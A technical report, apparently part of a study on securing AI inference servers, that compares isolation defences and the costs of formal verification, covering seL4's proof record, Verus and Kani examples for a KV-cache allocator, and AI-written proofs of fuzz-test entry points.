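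Confidential computing addresses a different threat, an untrustworthy host. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the host can't read, and the hardware encrypts data moving to and from the GPU. The customer can also check remotely which firmware and software are running. This could protect prompts even after a container escape gives an attacker control of the host. Confidential computing doesn't hide cache timing, because the shared cache is inside the protected program. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypted transfers, so the slowdown should be small while the model stays in GPU memory.

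Giving each customer a whole machine removes nearly all of these leaks. The extra cost depends on how busy the customer keeps the machine. A customer who uses it 10% of the time pays ten times as much per request as they would on a fully used shared machine, while one with steady traffic may pay hardly any more.

| Defence | Main cost | Protects against | Doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
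| Cache salts | First token 2% to 45% later in most tests | Cache timing between customers | Leaks from GPU memory, container escapes |
| Clearing memory | Very little | Leftover data | Timing, bit flips |
| ECC | 6.25% of memory, up to 10% of speed | Single bit flips | Several flips close together |
| MIG | Idle capacity, smaller models | Many leaks between programs on one GPU | Leaks within one server process |
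| Confidential computing | Slower transfers | A hostile or hijacked host | Cache timing |
| One machine per customer | Idle capacity | Nearly all leaks between customers | Theft of the provider's weights |

### What Rust, CHERI and proofs add

A cache hit is a fast but permitted memory access, so neither Rust nor CHERI blocks it. Rust's types can still help programmers apply a defence consistently by making the compiler reject any cache lookup without a salt, just as they can enforce address checks against request forgery.

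A proof could show that no request reuses a cache entry with another customer's salt. To rule out timing leaks as well, the proof's model has to include time. seL4's confidentiality theorem, for example, leaves time out.

Sun and Xiao did account for time, and proved that a server with a shared cache leaks nothing if it releases every reply exactly when it would have without sharing. The proof assumes, among other things, that each step finishes within a fixed time limit. When they tried fixed deadlines on a real GPU, a 2% safety margin still left an attacker with an advantage of 0.55. Skipping cached work leaves the GPU briefly idle, after which it runs faster and misses fewer deadlines. A 5% margin hid this difference in one run, but in a second run the server leaked at margins of 3%, 5% and 7%. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the hardware didn't meet its assumptions.

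### Spending on partitions or on code

Partitioning is clearly the better investment for preventing leaks between customers. Salting the cache needs little engineering, although the lost sharing can be expensive. Suppose a fleet costs $10 million a year and spends 30% of its GPU time on prefill, and sharing between customers currently avoids 9% to 25% of prefill work. Ending that sharing would cost about $300,000 to $1 million a year. Rewriting a 200,000-line runtime in Rust would cost $600,000 by the earlier estimate, but it would not protect against cache timing attacks.

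The argument is weaker for other kinds of harm. A dedicated machine keeps customers' prompts apart, but it still holds the provider's weights. A customer who exploits a memory flaw in the machine's image decoder may be able to steal them. A provider with 100 dedicated machines must protect 100 copies.

Partitions also depend on software. The driver sets up MIG, a hypervisor separates virtual machines, and the container toolkit is meant to isolate containers but has failed to do so. Safer code and proofs are worth funding for these programs because one mistake in them can remove the boundary between all the customers on a machine.

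## The cost record of the seL4 proofs

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales finished the proof in 2009 and have published detailed records of what it cost. Designing, writing and proving the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took about 23 person-years, including new tools, or $362 a line.

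### How refinement works

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that only the most basic functions run with full privileges. It manages memory, schedules threads and passes messages, while device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs.

The developers described the kernel at several levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each kernel call does. The executable design adds the algorithms and data structures the kernel uses to do it. The team wrote this design in Haskell, a functional programming language, and translated it automatically into Isabelle, the proof assistant that also checked CHERI's instruction sets. They then wrote the C code by hand to make it fast.

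Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, use the scheduler as an example.

```text
abstract specification   run any thread that is ready, or the idle thread
executable design        search the queues from the highest priority down
                         and run the first thread that is ready
C code                   follow linked lists of thread records to find it
```

Each level can do only what the level above allows, which is called refinement. To prove this, the team defined a relation between the states of the two levels and showed that every step preserves it.

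```text
if    R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can go from s to s′
then  the upper level can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds
```

Refinement proofs can be chained, so if the C code refines the executable design and the design refines the abstract specification, the C code also refines the specification. Refinement doesn't require the code to do everything the specification permits. The abstract specification above would allow a useless scheduler that always ran the idle thread, but the executable design rules it out.

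Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel call. For example, every back link in a list must point to the right record. The team proved more than 150 invariants. Each new one requires a proof that every kernel operation preserves it, including unrelated operations.

An automatic tool later extended the chain of proofs to the binary by comparing each compiled function with its C source. The proofs then no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct, but in 2014 the check reached its fullest coverage only at a lower optimisation level, which made kernel calls 15% to 38% slower. Even at that level, it left out a few functions that control the hardware directly.

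### Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality

The functional correctness theorem covers all calls to the kernel, including those from malicious programs. Besides memory safety, it guarantees that every call finishes.

The integrity theorem states that the kernel lets a program change memory only if an access policy, which lists each program's rights, allows the change. A related theorem shows that programs can't acquire rights beyond the policy.

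Confidentiality is harder to state, because reading a secret leaves no visible trace. The theorem therefore compares two runs of the system. If the runs differ only in customer B's prompt, and the policy allows no information to flow from B to A, then everything A can observe must be the same in both runs after any number of steps.

Refinement doesn't automatically preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to choose either 0 or 1 for a value that A can see. Code that copies one of B's secret bits into that value satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. The team had to remove such choices from the specification, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proof itself took 20.4 person-months.

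### What the proofs assume

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the trusted base includes the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines of boot code. It also includes the management of caches and address translation. The proofs assume that no device corrupts memory by writing to it directly.

The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing. It also requires the system to turn off all interrupts except the timer's, so drivers must repeatedly check whether their devices need attention, which would be awkward for a busy GPU server.

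The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified kernel code, including the boot code, and found defects in configurations without proofs, such as the multicore version. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is what one would expect if the proofs work and their assumptions are the weak points.

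### What the proofs cost

The fullest breakdown comes from Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel design and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design refines the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the design | 3 |
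| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof and the changes it required | 3.4 |
| Binary check | 2 |

The first five rows total 22.7 person-years, the basis for the figure of $362 a line. The security proofs cost another $78 a line. They were relatively cheap because the team could prove the security properties for the abstract specification, and the refinement proof showed that they also hold for the code.

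Klein and colleagues estimate that, now that the tools exist, the same team could design and prove a similar kernel in 8 person-years, or $127 per line of code. Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of the same family, took about 6 person-years. On these figures a proof adds only about a third to the cost, but the 8 person-years is the team's own forecast, made just after it finished seL4, and another team would have to learn the method first.

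The usual comparison with traditional certification is weaker because seL4's $362 a line excludes the costs of evaluation and certification. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of EAL6, the second-highest level of the international Common Criteria scheme, at $1,000 a line. microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog of seL4 co-designer Gernot Heiser, traces a figure of this size to the kernel vendor Green Hills, whose estimate included those costs.

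The C proof also found 144 bugs, while testing and early use had found 16. Some could have crashed the kernel or let attackers in. Dividing the full cost of the correctness proof, including tools, by 144 gives about $20,000 per bug. This overstates the cost per bug, because the earlier stage of the proof also found many mistakes in the design. Proving a mature inference server correct would probably uncover fewer bugs per line, because many more people have used and tested it.

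### Why the published totals differ

*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total for design, code and proof at about 25 person-years. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* also starts from 25 person-years, including exploratory work that the team later dropped, and attributes about 12 to the kernel proof. Toby (2015), a member of the team, wrote on the project's mailing list that 25 was an early raw figure and that the 2014 paper is the authoritative source.

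Klein's earlier paper gives a cost of $700 per line for 25 person-years of work and under $350 for 12. The 2014 paper gives $362 for nearly 23. The $350 and $362 figures are similar, but the first covers about half as much work as the second. The earlier paper must have assumed well over $200,000 per person-year, while the later one implies about $139,000.

Engineers now cost more. At $150 an hour, the rate used in the earlier estimate for a Rust rewrite, a person-year costs about $300,000. At that rate, the original project would cost about $780 a line, and repeating it would cost about $276 a line.

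Figures for the proof's size vary for similar reasons. The usual figure of 200,000 lines of Isabelle includes libraries and automatically generated proofs. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) puts the manually written proof at 165,000 lines. There are also two figures for the size of the code, because the original proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.

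### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

People often compare verified systems by their proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of code. seL4's is about 19. A lower ratio may simply mean that a project proved less.

A weak specification for a function that sorts a list might require only that the output be in order and have the same length as the input. A function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. A full specification must also require that each number appear as often in the output as in the input. The same sorting code can meet both specifications, but proving that it meets the full one takes a much longer proof.

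The 2025 post therefore adds the size of each specification. In the table below, CertiKOS is another operating-system kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor and Ironclad is a set of secure applications. Sizes are in thousands of lines.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
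| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

seL4 has the highest ratio to code but only half CertiKOS's ratio to specification. Ironclad's developers used automatic provers, which need less human work when they succeed but handle only simpler specifications.

### How effort grows with size

Even the ratio of proof to specification is a poor guide if proofs grow faster than specifications. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from seL4 and two other large projects. Proof length grew with the square of the number of definitions a statement depended on, so a statement with twice as many definitions needed a proof about four times as long.

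In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues combine this with two other patterns in the seL4 data. Specifications grew in proportion to code, and effort grew in proportion to proof length. Together, the three results suggest that effort grows with the square of a system's size.

The evidence for this last step is thin. The quadratic pattern applies to individual lemmas, not whole systems, and in most cases it is much weaker unless researchers discount details that the proof never uses. A wider study found the pattern in only about 50 of 200 collections of proofs, although those about software fitted it best. But quadratic growth is plausible, because a bigger system has both more invariants and more operations that could break them.

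Dividing a system into *k* independent parts should help.

```text
one system of size S      effort = c × S²
k parts of size S/k       effort = k × c × (S/k)² = c × S² / k
```

Dividing the code into ten equal parts and verifying each separately would take a tenth of the effort, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. seL4 gained little from this approach because nearly everything in a microkernel depends on everything else. An inference server should be easier to divide because it has more independent parts. Its tokenizer, for example, doesn't depend on how the KV cache works.

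### The cost of changing verified code

Klein and colleagues also recorded what happened to the proofs when the kernel changed.

| Change | Effort to repair the proofs |
|---|---|
| Local optimisation that took a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combined existing ones | Less than a week |
| Fast path for messages between programs | 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
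| One-use rights to reply to a message | About 1 person-year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on. The number of changed lines therefore predicts proof effort poorly. But verified code no longer needs bug fixes, as long as the specification is right and the proof's assumptions hold.

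If each of vLLM's roughly 64 daily changes took one person two or three days to verify, as a small seL4 optimisation does, keeping a proof current would require 128 to 192 people working every day. A proof is much more practical for a component that rarely changes, such as the code that decides which requests may share cache blocks. If that code had one small change a month, maintaining its proof would take one person two or three days each month.

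### Progress in 2026

seL4's proofs apply to particular processors and configurations, and extending them takes years. Proofcraft, a company founded in 2021, now does much of this work. Proofcraft (2026) announced on 29 June that it had proved functional correctness for the mixed-criticality (MCS) configuration on RISC-V. MCS lets urgent and less important tasks share a processor safely, for example in cars. It is the largest new feature in seL4 and changes much of the kernel. Proofcraft is now moving the proof to 64-bit Arm.

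On 21 August the company completed the confidentiality proof for seL4 on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. The functional correctness proof dates from 2024 and the integrity proof from 2025. This result matters more for AI serving than the MCS result because many cloud servers use 64-bit Arm processors.

Proofcraft also made the confidentiality guarantee easier to use. The theorem used to require one timetable, built into the kernel, for the whole life of the system. Since June, a system can switch between several timetables, such as one with long time slices for starting virtual machines and another with short slices for normal operation.

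Server processors have dozens of cores, but the seL4 proofs still cover only one. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on a true multicore kernel and on proofs about timing leaks.

### A million-line serving stack at seL4's rates

A serving stack with a million lines of code would be about 115 times the size of seL4. The estimates below use the forecast for a repeat project, which is 2 person-years for the kernel and 6 for the proof.

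```text
growth in proportion to size    8 × 115  =    920 person-years   $276 million
growth with the square (proof)  6 × 115² = 79,000 person-years   $24 billion
```

The lower estimate implicitly assumes that the stack divides cleanly into 115 parts the size of seL4. It is still about 90 times the $3 million that a Rust port would cost at $3 a line.

Even the higher figure could be too low. seL4's developers avoided concurrency by running the kernel on one core with interrupts mostly off, while an inference server has several processes and thousands of GPU threads running at once. They also wrote in a restricted form of C that bans calls through function pointers, and C++ libraries such as PyTorch make such calls constantly. Verifying GPU kernels would also require a formal model of the GPU and a definition of acceptable rounding error.

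Ordinary applications may take much less effort to verify, because they are usually more modular than microkernels and better languages can automate part of the proof. The seL4 group's language, Cogent, compiles to C and generates a proof that the translation is correct. Verifying part of a file system written in Cogent took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the team had verified only two operations, totalling 500 lines, and its file systems used about twice as much processor time as versions in C. AI can now write proofs too, which may reduce the effort far more than a new language does.

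These uncertainties make the million-line total almost useless as a forecast. Working out how few lines an operator would have to prove is more practical.

### A small verified kernel beneath an unverified server

Klein's earlier paper describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks without letting information pass between them. Each connection runs in its own copy of Linux, a copy that has about a million lines of code. Only seL4 and a 2,000-line program that starts and erases these copies have to be trusted.

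Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) recommend the same approach for other large systems in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, with a few tens of thousands of trusted lines of code in total. Several of them worked for General Dynamics, which sold products based on this kind of kernel. DARPA also tested the approach in an attack exercise on an autonomous helicopter running seL4. Its testers had full administrator access to a Linux virtual machine on board, but couldn't break out of it or affect the rest of the system.

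In a serving stack, seL4 could keep the web front end and image decoder in one virtual machine and the GPU workers in another, so an attacker who took over the decoder would have no direct access to the weights. The existing kernel proofs are free to use, so the operator would pay only for the new trusted code. Proving 2,000 lines of it would cost about $550,000 at $276 a line, roughly as much as porting a 200,000-line runtime to Rust. The port would remove most of the runtime's memory errors, while the isolation would limit the damage from any flaw in the runtime, including those in Python code.

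The main objection is that the GPU reads and writes the host's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the page tables that seL4 uses to keep programs apart. The seL4 project states that drivers for devices with DMA must be formally verified for the proofs to hold. Nobody has formally verified NVIDIA's driver, and its size and frequent updates make it a very poor candidate.

One way around this is an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. Klein's design relied on one to let untrusted software control network cards. An operator could put the GPU, its driver and the inference server in one virtual machine and use the IOMMU to stop the GPU from reaching other virtual machines' memory, so the driver could remain unverified. But the IOMMU and the code that configures it would become part of the trusted base. The operator would also need formally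 verified virtualisation support, which seL4 doesn't yet have for Intel's virtualisation hardware.

The kernel also can't monitor activity inside the GPU, so virtual machines that share one still need partitioning or memory clearing on the GPU itself. The strongest version of this design gives each virtual machine its own GPU, which adds the cost of idle GPU capacity to the cost of the proofs.

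## Tests of Verus, Kani and other Rust verifiers

Rust verifiers prove properties that the compiler doesn't check, such as that a program never uses an out-of-range index or that an allocator never gives out a block already in use. Engineers choose which functions to verify and how much to prove about each, so they can start with a few hundred lines. Five systems built with the verifier Verus needed about five lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. Kani, a more automatic tool from Amazon, found 11 bugs in four production codebases. Neither tool's developers list an inference server among their projects.

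### A block allocator in Verus

An inference server needs a function that finds a free block for the KV cache. This simple version keeps a list of which blocks are in use.

```rust
fn alloc(used: &mut Vec<bool>) -> Option<usize> {
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < used.len() {
        if !used[i] {
            used[i] = true;
            return Some(i);
        }
        i += 1;
    }
    None
}
```

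Without the line `used[i] = true`, the function would still compile, but it would give the same block to every customer. To rule this out, a programmer using Verus adds a contract to the function. Preconditions state what must be true before a call, and postconditions state what must be true when the function returns. `alloc` works on any list, so it needs only postconditions.

```rust
fn alloc(used: &mut Vec<bool>) -> (r: Option<usize>)
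    ensures match r {
        Some(b) => b < old(used)@.len() && !old(used)@[b as int]
            && used@ == old(used)@.update(b as int, true),
        None => used@ == old(used)@
            && forall|j: int| 0 <= j < used@.len() ==> used@[j],
    },
{
    // ... the code is as before, with these lines added to the loop:
        invariant
            i <= used@.len(),
            used@ == old(used)@,
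            forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> used@[j],
        decreases used@.len() - i,
}
```

Here `old(used)` is the list before the call, and `@` turns a list into a mathematical sequence. Under the contract, a returned block must have been free and must be the only one whose status changed, and the function may return `None` only if every block is in use.

Verus can't try every possible list, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass of the loop to the next. Here, the invariant is that the list hasn't changed and every block before `i` is in use.

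```text
start   i = 0, so there are no blocks before i
step    block i is in use, so every block before i + 1 is in use
end     i = length of the list, so every block is in use
```

The `decreases` line gives a number that shrinks on each pass but never goes below zero, which proves that the loop ends.

Verus turns all this into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. When Z3 can't finish a proof, the programmer adds hints, such as intermediate assertions or lemmas. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) gives the example of a lemma stating that no even number above 2 is prime, which the solver proves without help. Contracts, invariants and lemmas are ghost code, which Verus removes before compilation, so they don't slow the program down.

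A matching `free` function would have a precondition that the block is in use. Verus would then reject any caller that might free a block twice.

### How ownership simplifies the proof

In C, two pointers may refer to the same memory, so a write through one can change the value read through the other. A verifier for C has to rule this out repeatedly. In safe Rust, the compiler has already checked that no other part of the program can access `used` while `alloc` holds its mutable reference.

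In *Verus*, Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024) compared how long three verifiers took to check a function that repeatedly updates four linked lists. Verus's time grew by about 1.6 milliseconds with each added update. The time for Dafny, an older verifier with its own language, grew steeply. Low\*, another older tool, didn't finish when there was more than one update.

### The same allocator in Kani

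Kani needs no loop invariant. The programmer writes a harness, which looks like a unit test but covers many inputs at once.

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(9)]                         // 8 passes and the exit test
fn check_alloc() {
    let before: [bool; 8] = kani::any();   // all 256 patterns
    let mut used = before.to_vec();
    match alloc(&mut used) {
        Some(b) => {
            let mut expected = before;
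            expected[b] = true;
            assert!(!before[b] && used == expected);
        }
        None => assert!(before == [true; 8] && used == before),
    }
}
```

Kani uses a technique called bounded model checking. `kani::any()` produces a symbolic value, which stands for every possible value of its type. Kani replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and translates the result into one formula, whose solutions are inputs that break an assertion or cause a crash. If a solver finds one, Kani reports it as a counterexample. If a loop could run for more iterations than were copied, Kani reports a failure instead of a pass.

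A pass from Kani would show that `alloc` is correct for every list of eight blocks, and one from Verus would show this for lists of any length. If the programmer stored block numbers in 8 bits to save memory, block 256 would become block 0, which another customer might be using. Kani's check would still pass because a list of eight blocks is too short to expose the error, but Verus would reject the function.

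Raising Kani's limit on loop iterations can make a check impractically slow. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe a function from Amazon's Firecracker that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times, but Kani couldn't finish checking it within an hour. Using contracts and loop invariants, which Kani also supports, cut the time to 0.54 seconds. However, this faster check proved only that the result is positive, because the solver couldn't derive that the result divides both numbers.

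Neither version of the allocator proof covers a whole server. If the scheduler frees block 17 while a request is still using it, `alloc` will give the block to another request and still meet its specification. To prevent this, a Verus programmer could attach a ghost permission to each block. `alloc` would hand out the permission, `free` would take it back, and any code using the block would have to hold it. Rust's ownership rules apply to these permissions, so a request couldn't keep a copy after the block was freed. Blocks that requests share would need a more complicated scheme.

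### Systems built with Verus

Lattuada and colleagues verified five systems. They ported the first two in the table from older verifiers and wrote the other three for the study.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Trusted lines | Time to verify, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed key-value store | 1,533 | 4,509 | 2.9 | 1,613 | 18 s |
| Library for sharing data between threads | 736 | 5,237 | 7.1 | 369 | 9 s |
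| Operating-system page table | 400 | 5,329 | 13.3 | 1,117 | 34 s |
| Memory allocator | 3,178 | 13,703 | 4.3 | 282 | 55 s |
| Storage log | 739 | 2,913 | 3.9 | 1,284 | 6 s |

The trusted lines contain specifications and assumptions about hardware and other software, which people have to review because Verus can't check them. The page table has almost three times as many trusted lines as lines of code. The memory allocator has far fewer trusted lines relative to its code because its interface is simple, even though the code behind it is complicated. A KV cache allocator would probably be similar.

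The verified memory allocator guarantees that no two allocations overlap, even when several threads use it. It is a partial version of Microsoft's mimalloc and could run only 8 of the original's 19 speed tests. It matched mimalloc in two and took between 2 and 14 times as long in the rest. By contrast, the verified thread library matched the speed of its unverified original, and the verified storage log, which is part of a production codebase, was about as fast as a leading alternative.

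Other teams have used Verus to verify cluster controllers, a security module for confidential virtual machines and a microkernel called Atmosphere, which has 7.5 lines of proof per line of code. But few systems have been verified with Verus so far. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), a study of training AI to write Verus proofs, reports that eight projects make up nearly all the open-source systems verified with Verus and total under 200,000 lines.

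These evaluations measure lines and seconds more often than working hours. Milnes's *APAS-VERUS* reports that the verified version of a library of textbook algorithms took 1,123 hours with AI help. It has roughly 1.1 lines of specification and proof per line of code. At $150 an hour, and including an earlier unverified version and AI fees, the library cost between $3 and $4 per line of executable code, while repeating seL4 would cost about $276 a line. But the library is much easier to verify than a kernel because it doesn't control hardware and contains up to four variants of each algorithm. Its proofs also rely on some unproved axioms.

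### Kani on production code

Firecracker creates the small virtual machines behind Amazon's Lambda service. Its developers run 34 Kani harnesses on every code change, which takes 21 minutes. Kani found a rounding error that let a customer's virtual machine exceed its input and output limit by up to 0.01%. The error depended on sub-millisecond timing, which ordinary tests can't control. The harness replaced the system clock with a symbolic one, so Kani could consider every possible timing.

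In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the QUIC network protocol, a fuzzer ran one function 16.8 million times without finding a fault, but Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds. This was one of 11 bugs, and fuzzing found another of them in under a minute.

Six of the bugs were in Hifitime, a time-handling library for spacecraft software. Its early harnesses checked only for crashes, and 57 of 158 automatically generated ones timed out. Engineers then used an AI assistant to add 125 contract clauses to the 9,500-line library. Kani could then check a function once and use its contract wherever other code called it. One contract exposed a sign error in a calculation, which an existing test had missed because the test's expected answer contained the same error.

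Delmas and colleagues mostly work for Amazon, which develops Kani, and three of the four codebases are Amazon's. They note that most of the projects chose to use Kani, so the results may not be typical. Still, Kani found real bugs in well-tested Rust code and needed far fewer annotations than Verus normally does.

### The standard library contest

Rust's standard library has about 34,000 functions. Roughly 7,500 are unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe functions that contain unsafe code. In November 2024 Amazon and the Rust Foundation started a contest to prove that the library is free of undefined behaviour. Cook, Delmas and colleagues describe the results in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026).

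The organisers of the contest to verify the Rust standard library divide the work into challenges, each with a list of functions, permitted assumptions and success criteria. Le Blanc and Lam (2025) list prizes from $5,000 to $25,000 in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library*. The contest's handbook, *Verify Rust Standard Library*, requires that proofs run automatically and do not change how the library behaves. Two committee members must approve each solution.

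Kani was the first tool that the organisers admitted. They later added three more.

- ESBMC is another model checker, which works from Kani's translation of the Rust code.
- VeriFast uses separation logic, in which a proof tracks which code owns each piece of memory.
- Flux adds conditions to Rust's types, such as limits on a number.

Four more tools, including Verus and Creusot, were still under review when the Rust Foundation published *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026).

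By October 2025, contestants had solved 9 of 27 challenges: six with Kani, two with VeriFast and one by random testing, which isn't a proof. They wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in the first 15 months, but growth in new contracts levelled off around October 2025.

Amazon's engineers then built Autoharness, which writes a harness for each suitable function that calls it with symbolic inputs. Autoharness works without a description of the function's purpose, because Kani checks every function for the same kinds of undefined behaviour. The table shows the results for all 33,955 functions.

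| Autoharness result | Functions |
|---|---|
| Safe functions that passed | 10,194 |
| Safe functions containing unsafe code that passed | 970 |
| Unsafe functions that passed | 806 |
| Functions that didn't pass | 4,778 |
| Functions that Autoharness skipped | 17,207 |

About 35% of the functions passed, but the passes aren't equally valuable. If a safe function never reaches unsafe code, the compiler has already ruled out most undefined behaviour in it. Of the 806 unsafe functions, 622 passed without stated preconditions. Some of these are harmless, but others may be dangerous in ways Kani doesn't check. The strongest results are for the 989 functions, about 3% of the library, that contestants or Autoharness verified against contracts.

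VeriFast's proof of the library's linked list covers lists of any length. It verifies 19 functions directly, and five more follow from them. Bart Jacobs, one of VeriFast's developers, wrote this proof, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary Rust programmer could do with the tool.

The contest found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it led to fixes for incorrect documentation and for wrong results from some SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. The organisers take the lack of new vulnerabilities as a sign that the library's existing tests work well. But Microsoft researchers using AI agents found memory-safety mistakes in Rust's core and standard libraries, so the contest probably also missed some because of gaps in its coverage.

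Much of the library's most used code remains unverified, including large parts of `String` and of `Vec`, the list type in the allocator example. Autoharness skipped 9,635 generic functions, which work with many types of data, because Kani can check only one type at a time. By March 2026 nobody had solved the challenges on atomic types or `Arc`, which programs use to share data between threads. A new version of the library also comes out every six weeks, so somebody has to keep the proofs up to date.

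### Creusot, Prusti and Aeneas

Creusot and Prusti use contracts and automatic solvers, as Verus does, but focus on safe Rust. In tests by Lattuada and other Verus developers, Verus checked a singly linked list in 0.66 seconds, while Prusti took 18.8 seconds. For a doubly linked list, Verus took 1.15 seconds and Creusot took 30.8 seconds, while Prusti couldn't express the structure. In 2024, neither Creusot nor Prusti could verify concurrent code.

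Aeneas translates Rust into mathematical functions, and the programmer then proves theorems about them in a proof assistant such as Lean. This usually takes more manual work, but Lean checks every step of the proof. The translation from Rust still has to be trusted. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes using part of the same toolchain on Binder, a Linux driver that passes messages between programs.

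RefinedRust is designed to check Rust code in detail, including unsafe code. In *Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code*, Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues (2026) used it to verify the page allocator of ACE, a security monitor for low-level systems.

### Limits of these proofs

Milnes estimates that Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler and their libraries contain about 2 million lines of code. All of this is in the trusted base of a Verus proof. Z3 doesn't give Verus a proof that a smaller program could check, so a bug in Z3 could make Verus accept incorrect code.

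Verus supports only some unsafe Rust and rejects the rest. It can verify programs with several threads, but the programmer has to describe how the threads share data. Kani doesn't support threads or asynchronous code, which is common in Rust network servers. It also doesn't check Rust's aliasing rules, which limit how pointers to the same memory may coexist. Breaking these rules in unsafe code is undefined behaviour.

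Neither Verus nor Kani can verify CUDA code. The programmer has to replace a GPU launch with a stand-in when using Kani, or with a contract that the tool assumes is correct when using Verus. Even if a proof shows that the scheduler gives an attention kernel the right block number, the kernel might still read the wrong block.

Solvers can also be unpredictable. No algorithm can settle every statement about all the elements of a list, so Z3 uses patterns to choose which cases to try. The proof fails if Z3 tries too few cases or runs out of time trying too many. A small change elsewhere in a program can therefore make a valid proof fail. One of Milnes's proofs used up to 28 GB of memory, and an unnecessary assertion in another took 104 seconds of processor time. The Verus team has published a tool for diagnosing unstable proofs.

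### Which parts of an inference server fit

The best candidates have simple interfaces, few threads and serious consequences if they fail.

| Component | Suitable tool | What a proof could show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache allocator | Verus | Requests share a block only when the policy allows it | vLLM's version is in Python |
| Cache keys | Verus | Customers with different salts never share an entry | The proof must assume that hashes don't collide |
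| Model-file reader | Kani | No header up to a fixed size causes a crash | Large headers take too long to check |
| Messages between parts of the server | Verus | Decoding only returns data and has no other effect | Every part must adopt the new format |
| Virtual machine monitor | Kani | A customer's machine can't crash the monitor | Much of the code depends on hardware |
| GPU kernels and drivers | Neither | – | CUDA and C |

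The Verus team already lists Vest, a tool for verified message parsing, among Verus projects. Firecracker's developers use Kani to check how Firecracker handles hostile data from customers' virtual machines.

A 500-line KV cache manager would need about 2,500 lines of proof at the average rate for Verus's five systems. It would cost about $2,000 at the rate for Milnes's algorithms and $138,000 at the rate for repeating seL4. The real cost is probably between the two, because the cache manager is more complicated than a textbook algorithm but far simpler than a kernel.

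Verus could recheck a component of this size after each of vLLM's 64 daily changes, since even the memory allocator took less than a minute to check. People or AI agents would still have to repair any proofs that failed, though most changes to vLLM wouldn't affect a separate allocator.

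## Experiments with proofs written by AI

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, announced that Claude had proved that 239 test programs from 123 open-source libraries were free of crashes and memory errors. The work started from existing code and took a few weeks, whereas seL4's proofs took specialists years. Nobody has yet published a similar proof for an inference server.

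### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. Each library comes with small test programs, called entry points, that pass the fuzzer's bytes to the library. An entry point for an image decoder might look like this.

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Image *img = decode_image(data, size);
    if (img) {
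        assert(img->width <= MAX_WIDTH);
        free_image(img);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function millions of times with different bytes and watches for failures. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using AI to prove that the function also won't fail on inputs nobody has tried.

```text
fuzz test   for every input tried so far:   the program exits normally
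theorem     for every input under 64 MB:    the program exits normally
```

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Claude wrote them, and the proof assistant Rocq checked every step.

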